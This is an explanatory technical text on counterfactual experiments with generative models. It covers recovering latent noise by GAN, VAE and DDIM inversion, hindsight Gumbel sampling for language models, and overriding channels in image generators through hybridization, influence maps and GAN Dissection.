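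Numerical precision also limits which noise values can occur. In a test reported in a proposed change to vLLM, 200 million exponential random numbers in the usual 32-bit format included none below 2^(−24), or about 0.00000006, while the 64-bit format produced eight. Very small exponential numbers correspond to very large Gumbel numbers, which allow an improbable token to be chosen. In a second test with 262,144 very improbable tokens, theory predicted that one of them would be chosen in about 33 of 100,000 trials. This happened in 32 trials with the 64-bit version and in none with the 32-bit version. vLLM has an option for 64-bit noise. Turning it on between the original run and the rerun would change the noise, so the researcher has to record this setting as well.

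The safest procedure is to run both the original and the overridden model on the same machine, with the same software and batch size, and to repeat the original run several times before overriding anything. If the repeated runs give identical outputs, any difference in the overridden run comes from the override. If they do not, their differences show how much the output varies without an override, and a difference between one original text and one overridden text is weak evidence that the override had an effect.

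## Recovering the noise behind an existing output

Most generated images and texts reach a researcher without the random numbers used to generate them. To replay this noise, she must first infer it from the output, which is the abduction step of Pearl's procedure. She needs the weights, sampler settings and prompt, because they define the function she is inverting. The result depends on how many noise values could have produced the output and how accurately she can run the computation in reverse.

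### Inverting a GAN or a VAE

The counterfactual mapping of Besserve and colleagues requires an injective generator, one in which no two latent vectors produce the same image. The two-pixel generator from the first section is injective, but it would not be if it displayed only its first pixel, which equals 3 × Z1 + Z2. A pixel value of 1.7 could then come from any pair (Z1, Z2) on the line from about (0.23, 1) to (0.57, 0). Overriding V1 with 0 leaves Z1 + Z2, which ranges from about 0.57 to 1.23 across these pairs, so the same image has a range of counterfactuals.

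Besserve and colleagues also require a continuous inverse, so that a small change in the image changes the latent vector only slightly. They prove that an injective generator has a continuous inverse if every latent number lies in a bounded interval, as in the many GANs that use uniform noise. For VAEs, whose normally distributed latent numbers are unbounded, they suggest restricting each number to an interval that contains most of the probability, which approximates the original model for most samples. They assume injectivity, which is plausible when 128 latent numbers determine tens of thousands of pixel values, but ordinary training does not enforce it.

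A trained network comes with no formula for its inverse, even if one exists. One solution is to search for the latent vector. The researcher guesses a vector, generates its image, measures the difference from the target and adjusts the vector by gradient descent. The search can get stuck at a vector that is better than its neighbours but still wrong, so it helps to start from several points. Another solution is an encoder, a second network that predicts the latent vector from the image in a single pass. It is faster but usually less exact, and its prediction can be used as the starting point for a search. A VAE already has an encoder from its training, which outputs a mean and a spread for each latent number. This gives an approximate distribution over the noise instead of a single answer.

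Both methods return an estimate ẑ whose image g(ẑ) differs somewhat from the observed image y. If the researcher overrides the model, runs it on ẑ and compares the result with y, the difference has two parts:

g_h(ẑ) − y = [g_h(ẑ) − g(ẑ)] + [g(ẑ) − y]

The first bracket is the effect of the override on the unit ẑ, and the second is the reconstruction error. Suppose the true noise in the two-pixel generator is (0.5, 0.2) and a search returns (0.5, 0.3). The reconstruction is then (1.8, 0.8) instead of (1.7, 0.7). Overriding V1 with 0 gives (0.8, 0.8). The second pixel is now 0.1 higher than in the original image, although V1 has no influence on it. Comparing with the reconstruction instead gives the correct effect, −1.0 on the first pixel and 0 on the second.

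That comparison does not help when the error is in Z1, which determines the size of the effect. If the search returns (0.45, 0.25), the reconstruction is (1.6, 0.7), and the override appears to lower the first pixel by 0.9 instead of 1.0. The 0.9 is the correct answer for a different unit, the one whose noise is (0.45, 0.25).

### Running DDIM backwards

Under DDIM, the deterministic diffusion sampler, abduction means going back step by step from the finished image to the starting grid. A single step has the form

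x_(t−1) = m × x_t + n × e(x_t)

where m and n are known numbers and e(x_t) is the network's estimate of the noise. Solving for the earlier, noisier grid gives

x_t = (x_(t−1) − n × e(x_t)) / m

The unknown x_t appears on both sides of the equation because it is also the network's input. *DDIM inversion*, which Song, Meng and Ermon described along with the sampler, feeds the network x_(t−1) instead. This works well if x_(t−1) and x_t are similar.

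In the single-pixel example from the previous section, m is 1.33, n is −0.47, and a pixel of 1 becomes 1.1. Suppose the network's estimate is always half the pixel value. Inversion should return 1, but it uses the estimate for 1.1 and returns 1.0175. The next inversion step starts from this wrong value and adds its own error. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) notes that errors accumulate in this way and make the reconstruction imperfect. More steps bring neighbouring grids closer together, but *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) found that the error in the first inversion steps, next to the clean image, stays large even with 1,000 steps.

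*Fixed-point iteration* repeats the calculation, each time using the previous result as the network's input. In the example, 1.0175 leads to 1.003 and then to 1.0005, because each round multiplies the error by 0.175. If the estimate changed six times as steeply with the pixel value, each round would multiply the error by 1.05, and the results would move away from the answer.

This danger arises in text-to-image models because of *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler multiplies the difference by a guidance scale. A high scale makes images match their prompts better but can also make the estimate much more sensitive to the grid.

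In *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) measured how often inversion succeeds under these conditions. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, with 50 DDIM steps and a guidance scale of 7. They generated 7,000 images from 700 prompts and 10 starting grids, inverted each image by fixed-point iteration with the same prompt and scale, and regenerated it from the recovered grid. They report how closely the regenerated image matches the original as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, 40 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5, and 10 dB to about 80.

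The median reconstruction scored 46 dB, close to a perfect copy, but results ranged from 6 to 70 dB, so a good average does not guarantee a good reconstruction of a particular image. Images of a squirrel on a wooden fence averaged 14 dB and images of a yellow apple on a wooden table 45 dB. For "a plant against a wall", one starting grid gave 64.5 dB and another 8.6 dB. The prompt alone explained 39 per cent of the variance and the starting grid alone less than 1 per cent, so no grid was easy or hard for all prompts. Prompts that push the image harder through guidance tended to give worse reconstructions, but the strength of the push did not predict which images of the plant would fail.

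Many users lower the guidance scale during inversion to keep it stable. This may be fine for editing, but the scale is part of the computation that produced the image, so a noise grid recovered at a lower scale corresponds to a different sampler.

The test by Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues also left out the error from compressing the picture. Stable Diffusion generates a small compressed grid, which the decoder of a VAE expands into the picture. They started the inversion from that grid, but someone who has only the picture must first compress it with the VAE's encoder, which loses some detail. In the experiments of *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025), this loss limited accuracy. With eight steps, DDIM inversion reached 35.9 dB, and a solver designed to be reversible came within 0.1 dB of it, because neither could do better than the VAE's own reconstruction.

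A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong noise. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani tested inversion methods on pixel-space models of faces, bedrooms and churches, which use no VAE or prompt. They drew the starting noise themselves, so they could compare the recovered noise with the true noise. Existing methods reproduced the images reasonably well but did not recover the true noise.

They also generated images from points between the true grid and the recovered one. If the recovered grid is good, these images should all resemble the original. Fixed-point methods reconstructed the original well but did poorly on this test, while plain DDIM inversion did the opposite. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani got better results on all their measures by using gradient descent for the first inversion step and fixed-point iteration for the rest.

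This matters more for a counterfactual than for copying a picture, because two starting grids of noise can produce almost the same image in the original model but different images once an override changes the steps in between.

### Recovering the noise of a stochastic sampler

DDPM uses far more random numbers than the image has pixel values, so infinitely many sequences of noise grids produce the same picture. A researcher can easily find one by inventing the intermediate images and calculating the noise that leads from each one to the next. That noise is the difference between the next image and what the sampler would have computed without new noise, divided by the noise level s_t.

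The choice among these sequences matters because sequences that reproduce the same output can give different counterfactuals. For a single pixel, with the noise levels used before and a network estimate of half the pixel value, the DDPM step gives 0.97 × x_t + 0.50 × n_t. A result of 1.2 could have come from x_t = 1 and n_t = 0.47, or from x_t = 0.5 and n_t = 1.44. If an override halves the network's estimate, the first pair gives 1.38 and the second gives 1.29.

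Pearl's procedure would weight the noise sequences by their probability given the image. Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, instead chose a sequence suited to editing. Their method creates each intermediate image by mixing the finished picture with its own independent random grid, then calculates the noise needed to get from each image to the next. It recomputes each intermediate image along the way to keep rounding errors from accumulating, so it can reproduce any picture to machine precision.

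The intermediate images have unrelated noise, so they lie further apart than in ordinary sampling. As a result, the recovered noise grids have a larger variance than those the sampler draws, and grids from consecutive steps are negatively correlated. These properties help with editing. If a user keeps the recovered noise and changes the prompt from "a photo of a black car" to "a photo of a red car", the image keeps its composition.

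Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues also tried this with images the model had generated itself, using the true noise, and a new prompt then changed the image's structure. In this setting, the true noise gives the actual counterfactual, which looks less like the original than the edit made through inversion does. The similarity that users like comes partly from the inversion method, so it is weak evidence that the model treats colour and composition separately.

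Other exact methods have a similar limitation. EDICT, which Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues describe as mathematically exact, keeps two coupled grids and uses each to invert the other, which doubles the computation. But it inverts its own modified sampler, so for an image that ordinary DDIM produced, it returns noise from which EDICT would have produced that image.

### Hindsight Gumbel sampling

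Abduction is simpler for a language model, because the text itself contains everything needed to recompute the logits. At each position, the tokens so far determine the logits, and the next token shows which sum of logit and Gumbel noise was the largest. Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values that fit this information, a procedure called *hindsight Gumbel sampling*. For each position, it has three steps:

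1. Draw the largest sum M from a Gumbel distribution shifted by L, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits. With a uniform random number u, this is M = L − log(−log u).
2. For every other token i, draw a sum S_i from the Gumbel distribution shifted by its logit l_i, truncated so that it cannot exceed M. With a new uniform number u_i, this is S_i = l_i − log(e^(l_i − M) − log u_i).
3. Subtract each token's logit from its sum. The remainder is its noise.

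The first step works because the size of the largest sum is independent of which token attains it. In the earlier proof, the token with the shortest waiting time T_i was selected, and that shortest time has the same distribution whichever token is selected. The second step works because the other tokens' times exceed the shortest time by independent exponential amounts.

For example, let the vocabulary be A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let the observed token be C. The logits can be the logarithms of the probabilities, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, which makes L zero. If u is 0.5, then M = −log(−log 0.5) = 0.37, which is the value for C. For A, a random number of 0.6 gives a value of −0.69 − log(e^(−0.69 − 0.37) − log 0.6) = −0.54. For B, a random number of 0.4 gives −1.32. Subtracting each token's logit from its value gives noise of 0.15 for A, −0.12 for B and 1.98 for C.

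If nothing changes in the model, adding the logits back restores the three sums. C's sum is the largest by construction, so the rerun reproduces the observed token. The table also shows the result of the override from the previous section, which changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The second draw uses the random numbers 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 for A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
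| First draw: noise | 0.15 | −0.12 | 1.98 | |
| Sum without override | −0.54 | −1.32 | 0.37 | C |
| Sum with override | −1.05 | −0.81 | 0.37 | C |
| Second draw: noise | −0.15 | 0.53 | 1.13 | |
| Sum without override | −0.84 | −0.67 | −0.48 | C |
| Sum with override | −1.35 | −0.16 | −0.48 | B |

Both draws produce the observed C, but only the first still produces it after the override. Over many draws, C remains in five out of six cases, matching the earlier calculation.

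For a whole text, Ravfogel and colleagues carry out the three steps at every position and then run the overridden model with the recovered noise. Given the text, the noise at each position is independent of the noise at the others, so they can draw it in any order. If the new text is longer than the original, they draw ordinary Gumbel noise for the extra positions.

### One text, many counterfactuals

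An observed text only narrows down the noise that could have produced it, so any counterfactual sentence is one sample from a distribution. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, a language model wrote that Ahmed Hosny was an Egyptian weightlifter, and in the counterfactual from a version of the model trained to follow instructions, he was a squash player. Another noise sample consistent with the original text might have produced a different sport.

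The number of possible texts grows quickly with length. If each of 20 tokens had a 5/6 chance of staying the same under an override, all 20 would stay the same in fewer than 3 per cent of draws, even before counting the effect of one changed token on the next. It is better to draw the noise a hundred times and report how often the feature of interest changes.

A token reveals more about the noise when its probability p is lower. The recovered noise for the observed token averages 0.58 − log p, while ordinary Gumbel noise averages 0.58. A token that the model was almost certain to produce therefore reveals almost nothing about the noise. For a token with a probability of 0.2, the average is 2.2, and for one with a probability of 0.001, it is 7.5. With noise that large, a moderate override will usually leave the token unchanged.

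### Photographs and human writing

The same procedures can be applied to a photograph or a human-written text, although no latent noise produced either of them. A GAN search returns the vector whose image is closest to the photograph. Edit-friendly inversion reproduces the photograph exactly but may need noise that the sampler would almost never draw. Hindsight Gumbel sampling reproduces any text with nonzero probability under the model, and it assigns large noise values wherever the author chose a word with low probability. The recovered noise measures the gap between the model and the object and doesn't describe how the photographer or author worked.

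McNichols and colleagues studied student writing using 4,689 summaries by American schoolchildren and 2,279 essays by university students learning English, all scored by experts. For each selected text, they recovered the noise that would have made a language model write it, then asked the model for a version with a different score and replayed the noise at reduced strength.

They measured similarity to the student's text by edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the score, they used a second language model as a judge and calculated its agreement with the requested score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They also fine-tuned the writing model, first on student work and then on pairs of texts with better and worse matches to a requested score. The most informative comparison is between versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

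| Version | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: score agreement | Essays: similarity | Essays: score agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no recovered noise | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| No fine-tuning, recovered noise | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Trained on student work, recovered noise | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| Both stages of training, no recovered noise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
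| Both stages of training, recovered noise | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

In the fully trained model, the noise made the rewrites more similar to the originals but lowered score agreement, slightly for summaries and considerably for essays. Four experienced English teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries. One summary in each pair came from this system and the other from a model simply instructed to make minimal edits. The teachers judged the system's version more similar to the original in 64 comparisons and the other model's in 39, with 97 ties. They found no significant difference in usefulness for teaching.

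Noise recovered with a model trained on student work preserved the same student texts much better, which shows that the noise depends on the model as well as the text. McNichols and colleagues explain that an ordinary model gives student writing a low probability, so the noise recovered with it is more like a residual. They describe their results as counterfactuals under a stand-in model, and note that real students plan, revise and go back to earlier sentences.

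The method also departs from a unit-level counterfactual in its recovery step, which saves computation by requiring the largest sum to exceed the largest logit. Under the exact procedure, the largest sum falls below that logit in about 14 per cent of draws in the three-token example. The requirement has little effect there, changing the chance that C survives the override only from 0.833 to 0.835.

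Reducing the noise strength has a larger effect. McNichols and colleagues multiplied the noise by 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. Multiplying the first draw in the table above by 0.1 gives sums, without any override, of −0.68 for A, −1.22 for B and −1.41 for C. The rerun therefore produces A instead of the observed C, even though the model and prompt are the same.

### Reconstruct first, then override

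As with recorded noise, the first test of recovered noise is to rerun the model without an override. For text sampled with Gumbel-max, every token should match the original output. A mismatch points to a programming error, a wrong setting, rounding, or a different division of the text into tokens, since several token sequences can spell the same words. For images, the researcher should measure the reconstruction error with the same metric she will use for the override, and check where in the picture the error occurs. If the reconstruction blurs a face by as much as the override appears to change it, the experiment can't establish whether the override affected the face.

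The researcher should then compare the overridden output with the reconstruction and report the reconstruction error alongside the effect. Some inversion methods, such as edit-friendly inversion and hindsight Gumbel sampling, reproduce every input by design, so a perfect reconstruction from them only confirms that the code works.

For images, she can do a more demanding check if she can run the generator herself. She generates a set of similar images, saves their noise, and then recovers the noise from the images alone. She applies the planned override to each image twice, once with the saved noise and once with the recovered noise. The difference between the two results is the error that inversion adds to the counterfactual, which she can't measure by checking only the reconstruction.

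## Choosing the internal variables and the replacement values in an image generator

Once the researcher has the noise, she has to decide which internal variables to override and what to put in their place. She can't try every option in an image generator, because one layer may have 512 channels, and there are more than 10^35 ways to pick 20 of them. The replacement value matters as much as the choice of channels, because setting a channel to zero has a different effect from giving it the value from another picture.

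### Channels, groups and directions

The simplest override replaces the values of one channel. A channel is easy to find in the code, so anyone with the same model can repeat the test. The researcher can also replace only part of the channel's grid, which mainly changes the corresponding part of the picture. But replacing one channel often has little visible effect, since other channels may have a similar function. Besserve and colleagues argue that the activity of many neurons can be so closely linked that it only makes sense to study them in groups.

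Overriding a group of channels has a larger effect, but the researcher first needs a way to form the groups. If a group mixes channels that affect the hair with channels that affect the background, overriding it will change both. At the extreme, overriding a group that contains every channel in a layer replaces everything the layer computes.

A third option is a direction in activation space. At each place in the image, the activations of all channels form a vector, and a direction is a weighted combination of channels. Suppose two channels have the values (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of this direction in the vector is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. To remove it, the researcher subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). Many networks set negative activations to zero, and in those networks the value −1.08 could never occur without the override.

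Directions are useful if one channel contributes to several features or one feature depends on many channels. *DUNE* (2026) provides evidence of the first problem in DINOv2, a network that analyses images rather than generating them. A clustering algorithm left some neurons whole and split others into as many as eight parts, each responding to a different kind of picture. In one test, suppressing the parts connected with laptops removed the laptop from a photograph's caption but left the man and the couch. Switching off the whole neurons might have removed other content too. Directions are hard to find because there are infinitely many, but a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the activations, can suggest candidates.

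### Zero, a constant, a scaled value or another sample's value

The two-pixel generator from the first section shows how the replacement value affects the result. Its variables are V1 := 2 × Z1 and V2 := Z1 + Z2, and its output is (V1 + V2, V2). The table shows the results for two units under different overrides of V1.

| Replacement for V1 | Unit (0.5, 0.2) | Unit (0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.7, 0.7) | (2.9, 1.1) |
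| Zero | (0.7, 0.7) | (1.1, 1.1) |
| Its average, 1 | (1.7, 0.7) | (2.1, 1.1) |
| Half its value | (1.2, 0.7) | (2.0, 1.1) |
| Its value in the unit (0.2, 0.6), which is 0.4 | (1.1, 0.7) | (1.5, 1.1) |

Setting a channel to zero is a natural way to find out what it contributes, and it requires no other images. Zero is also a common activation value in networks that turn negative activations into zeros. But some channels are rarely zero, and overriding them with zero gives the later layers unusual inputs.

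A constant replacement value, such as the channel's average, is the same for every image. The constant can also be the channel's typical value where a certain object appears, which makes it possible to add that object to a picture. But using the average has no effect on a unit that already has that value, as the first unit in the table shows. The average may also be a value that never occurs. For example, if a channel is 0 in half of all images and 10 in the other half, its average is 5.

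Scaling keeps the channel's spatial pattern and changes only its strength. The researcher can try several factors to see whether the picture changes gradually or all at once. Scaling cannot activate a channel whose values are all zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

A channel's value from another sample, including its spatial pattern, is one the channel produces in normal operation. If the researcher takes the values for a whole group of channels from the same sample, they also keep their usual relations to each other, though they may never normally occur alongside the values in the rest of the layer. The result depends on the sample, so she needs to try many before describing what the channels do in general.

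### Hybridization

Besserve and colleagues use values from other samples because they want the overridden model to produce images like those of the original. They call the procedure *hybridization*. For a chosen set of channels in one layer, it works as follows:

1. Draw two independent units, z1 and z2, and generate an image from each. These are Original 1 and Original 2.
2. Save the values that the chosen channels took in the run for Original 2.
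3. Run the generator on z1 again. At the chosen layer, replace the values of the chosen channels with the saved ones, keep all other channels as they are, and compute the rest of the network.

The hybrid is a unit-level counterfactual for z1, and the override is a constant, even though its value comes from z2. The hybrid is the image version of the patching experiment with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

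In the two-pixel generator, z1 = (0.5, 0.2) produces Original 1, (1.7, 0.7), and z2 = (0.2, 0.6) produces Original 2, (1.2, 0.8). Replacing V1 in Original 1 with its value from Original 2 produces the hybrid (1.1, 0.7). Doing the reverse produces (1.8, 0.8), so the two samples yield two different hybrids for the same variable.

### Influence maps

A single hybrid shows what the channels did for one pair of images. To find out which parts of the picture they usually affect, Besserve and colleagues generate many random pairs, make a hybrid from each, and calculate how much every pixel differs from Original 1. The average of these differences is the *influence map*:

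influence map = average over z1 and z2 of |g_h(z1) − g(z1)|

Here h sets the chosen channels to the values they have under z2. Averaging over the colours gives a greyscale picture that is brightest where the channels have the most effect. Averaging over the pixels as well gives a single number for their overall influence.

The vertical bars make a change count the same whether the pixel becomes brighter or darker. If a group of channels controls hair, replacing its values may turn dark hair blond in one pair of samples and blond hair dark in the next. Without the bars, these changes could cancel out, leaving an average close to zero even though the hair changed every time.

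In the two-pixel generator, z1 and z2 come from the same distribution, so the increases and decreases in the first pixel from replacing V1 average to exactly zero. The mean absolute change is 0.67 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. Replacing V2 gives a mean absolute change of 0.47 for each pixel. The two maps correctly show that V1 affects only the first pixel and V2 affects both.

Because the map uses absolute values, it doesn't show what kind of change a channel makes. A channel that alters hair colour and one that alters hair texture can have the same map.

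### Grouping channels by their influence maps

Besserve and colleagues use influence maps to group channels without human labels. They first compute a map for each channel and smooth it by averaging over a small sliding window. Then they set the brightest quarter of each map's pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.

The threshold makes the maps easy to compare, but it discards the size of the effects. A channel with a tiny effect gets as many ones as a channel that changes the whole face. A channel that affects all pixels almost equally also has a quarter of its map set to one, which may reflect only small differences.

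The next step is *non-negative matrix factorization*. The binary maps form a matrix S with one row per channel and one column per pixel. The algorithm looks for two smaller matrices, without negative numbers, whose product is close to S:

S ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a template, a picture of one region of the image. Each row of W contains the weights that combine the templates into one channel's map. Because no number in H or W is negative, the templates can't cancel each other, so they tend to resemble parts of the image. A channel with a weight of 0.9 for a hair template and 0.2 for a face template belongs to the hair group. The researcher chooses the number of templates.

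Last, she repeats the hybridization with all the channels in one group. If the group has a distinct role, the hybrid should take one aspect of the picture from Original 2 and the rest from Original 1.

Besserve and colleagues prove that this factorization finds the correct groups in a simple model network. The proof requires each group to affect some pixels that no other group affects, which is plausible for an object in the centre and a background at the edges. Each group in the model network also has its own latent number, whereas in most trained generators the channels of a layer share the same latent numbers. The proof gives a reason why the method can work, but it does not guarantee that the groups in a real generator are modular, meaning that their values combine freely with those of the remaining channels.

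Sorting by location also works best if the images are aligned. In cropped portraits, the hair is nearly always at the top, so the average map of a hair channel is clear. In street photographs, a tree can be anywhere, so the average map of a tree channel would be blurred over much of the picture.

### Hybrid faces

The first tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Besserve and colleagues trained a VAE on it, grouped the channels and made hybrids at an intermediate layer. With three groups, the templates corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. Overriding the face group gave Original 1 the facial features of Original 2 and preserved the hair, with no visible seam.

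To check the number of groups, they randomly divided the influence maps into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so that the runs shared only one part. They measured how often the runs gave the same label to the channels in the shared part. Agreement was above 90 per cent with three groups and dropped considerably with four. The matrix factorization also gave more stable groups than k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The grouping is therefore repeatable for this model, but a stable group may not match anything a person would name.

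DCGAN, a GAN with a similar architecture, divided the image less neatly than the VAE. Three groups again seemed the best choice, but one covered the eyes, mouth and top of the head, another the rest of the face, and the third the sides of the image, including both hair and background. The hybrids still looked good. The VAE's neater division may be partly due to its training, which encourages the latent numbers to represent separate features, but one model of each kind is too few to tell.

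The third face generator, BEGAN, produces larger and sharper images. To get a noticeable effect, Besserve and colleagues had to override channels of the same group in two successive layers, the fifth and sixth, instead of just one. One group then transferred the hair, another the mouth, nose and contours of the eyes, and the third the eyelids and the shape of the face. The portraits were cropped more tightly than before, which left little background for a separate group to control. Comparing image statistics showed only a mild loss of quality.

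### Hybrids across ImageNet classes

BigGAN is a larger generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. It takes a class label along with the noise and has 12 blocks with four convolutional layers each. Besserve and colleagues used the published model without retraining it and made hybrids from images of different classes, again by overriding two successive layers within a block.

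Overrides in the seventh block combined a cock with an ostrich. Some hybrids had a very similar bird in the foreground but a different background. Combining a koala with a teddy bear produced one image of a teddy bear in a tree and another of an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour against a wooden indoor background. The second image suggests that the groups do not always divide an image into object and background.

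The quality of the hybrids varied, and one of the three groups in the sixth block gave visibly poorer hybrids of koalas and teddy bears. The evidence for BigGAN is mainly example pictures, along with a test of whether image classifiers recognised the hybrids, so it is hard to judge how often the method succeeds. In the abstract of the published version, Besserve and colleagues report modularity only "to a certain degree".

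In a follow-up, *A theory of independent mechanisms for extrapolation in generative models* (2020), experiments with faces gave a similarly limited result, indicating that successive layers of a generator act as independent mechanisms to some extent. The paper also shows how a generator with more parameters than it needs can be worse at extrapolating, which is a reason not to expect cleaner groups just because a model is larger.

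### How the original sample leaks past an override

The need to override two layers points to a general problem in networks where information can bypass a layer. If each layer receives only the output of the previous one, replacing all channels of a layer with those of Original 2 produces Original 2 exactly, since nothing from Original 1 reaches the later layers. This does not hold in BigGAN, because information about Original 1 can reach later layers by other routes.

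One route around an override is the *skip connection*, which adds a block's input x to the result f of its convolutional layers, so that the block computes y := x + f. Suppose x is 3 and f is 1 for Original 1, giving y = 4, while x is 5 and f is 2 for Original 2, giving y = 7. If the researcher replaces f in Original 1 with the value from Original 2, y becomes 5 rather than 7, because the skip connection still adds the x from Original 1.

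The researcher could close this route by setting y itself to 7, but each BigGAN block also receives the latent vector and the class label directly. Suppose the next block computes w := y × s, where s depends on the latent vector and is 0.5 for Original 1 and 1 for Original 2. Then w is 3.5 in the hybrid, which keeps Original 1's latent vector, and 7 in Original 2. Similarly, if the researcher replaces channels in a koala image with channels from a teddy bear image, all later blocks still receive the koala's latent vector and the label "koala".

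Other generators have similar routes. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* explains that StyleGAN converts the latent vector into a second vector, then uses that to compute settings, called styles, for layers throughout the network. Overriding one layer therefore leaves the styles of later layers unchanged.

Leakage can affect groups of channels even without these extra inputs. Each channel usually combines many channels from the previous layer, including those the researcher did not replace. If she overrides the hair channels in layer 5, the hair channels in layer 6 will therefore be a mixture of both samples. Overriding the hair channels in layer 6 as well removes the mixture there. Besserve and colleagues think BEGAN needed overrides in more than one layer because it has more layers than the earlier face models. Its skip connections may also have contributed.

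The counterfactual is still valid when there is leakage, because its definition lets every variable outside the chosen set follow its usual rules. But leakage makes a weak result ambiguous. If the picture hardly changes, the channels may be unimportant, or the same information may have reached the output by another route. The researcher can test for leakage by replacing a whole layer with its values from Original 2. Any remaining difference between the hybrid and Original 2 must come from information that bypasses the layer.

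### GAN Dissection

Influence maps show where channels have an effect, but a person has to decide what each region represents. Bau, Zhu and colleagues started from named objects instead in *GAN Dissection* (2018). They studied Progressive GANs that generate scenes such as kitchens, churches and conference rooms. They call each channel a unit, a word with a different meaning in Pearl's theory.

The method uses a segmentation model, a network trained to mark which pixels of an image belong to a tree, a table or another object. The model recognises 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials. For each channel, the method enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the image, marks the pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold, and compares the marked area with the area of each object.

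*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how closely the area where a channel is active matches the area an object occupies. It is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If a channel is active on 300 pixels, a tree occupies 400 and the overlap is 200, the IoU is 200 / 500 = 0.4. Bau and colleagues calculate it over many images. One channel in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and shape.

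In a living-room generator, the first layer had almost no channels that matched objects. Layers 4 to 7 had many, while the channels in layers 10 and beyond mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A researcher who wants to remove a sofa should therefore start with the middle layers of such a network.

A channel that is active wherever a tree appears may not cause the tree. Bau and colleagues tested for causation by switching channels off and on with the noise fixed. They switched channels off by setting them to zero, and on by setting each to a constant, its average activation at places where the object appears. They measured the effect as the share of tree pixels with the channels on minus the share with them off, averaged over places and images.

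There were too many possible groups of channels to try them all, so each channel was given a number α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the channel keeps its value, with α = 1 the override replaces it completely, and values in between mix the two. An optimiser started from the IoU scores and adjusted all the α values to increase the effect on the chosen object, with a penalty for large values. The 20 channels with the highest α formed the group for that object.

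### Removing and adding objects

Switching off 20 of the 512 channels in one layer of a conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that it always belongs in the scene. A simpler explanation is that more than 20 channels contribute to such objects. Bau and colleagues counted 31 channels that matched tables or parts of tables in the dining-room generator, and 65 that matched sofas in the living-room one.

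In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report that removing 20 tree channels from a generator of church images eliminated more than half of the tree pixels. Parts of buildings appeared where the trees had been, as if the trees had been hiding them. The later layers could have filled the gap after the override, so this result doesn't show that the generator had already computed the hidden walls.

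Success in adding objects depended much more on the surroundings. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door channels at one location in church images. On a building, this could produce a door whose size, material and orientation matched the wall. In the sky or on a tree, the same values produced nothing. The change grew through the network until layer 12, and its effect near the output was larger around buildings than around trees and sky.

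The most practical experiment concerned visual defects. In about ten minutes, a person looking at the images that most activated each channel could find 20 channels associated with distorted patches. Bau and colleagues set these channels to zero and compared the images before and after:

| | Distance from real images (FID) | Viewers who preferred the changed image |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | |
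| 20 defect channels off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random channels off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Switching off 20 random channels is an important control because it shows that the improvement depended on which channels were switched off. However, the FID was computed on generated images that strongly activated the defect channels. The scores therefore show that the method repaired bad images, but they don't measure how much it improved the generator's average output.

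### What labels add and what they require

With labels, a researcher can measure a specific outcome, such as how many tree pixels an override removed, whereas an influence map records any change. Labels also let a program search for the channels behind a chosen object and compare different generators. The segmentation model finds the object separately in each image, so the object can appear in different places, whereas grouping by influence maps requires it to stay in the same place.

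The segmentation model can only find objects on its list. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the 512 channels of one layer in a living-room generator, based on the images that activated each channel most. For 201 channels, at least half of the answers used the same word. The segmentation model gave a confident label to 154 of these, and people rated 149 of those labels as accurate. For the other 47 channels, it missed something that people recognised. One of them was active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the model had no label for.

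The segmentation model also has to work on generated images, which may not look like the photographs it was trained on. When it was applied to an older GAN that generated distorted bedrooms, some of the GAN's channels were wrongly labeled as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues could remove many of these false labels by ignoring channels associated with unrealistic images.

A correct label does not show that a channel is necessary for producing the labelled object. In the kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, the activation of one channel predicted with 78 per cent accuracy whether a picture contained a large window, so "window" is a reasonable label. But the generator also drew windows in pictures where this channel was inactive, and setting it to zero in those pictures would change nothing.

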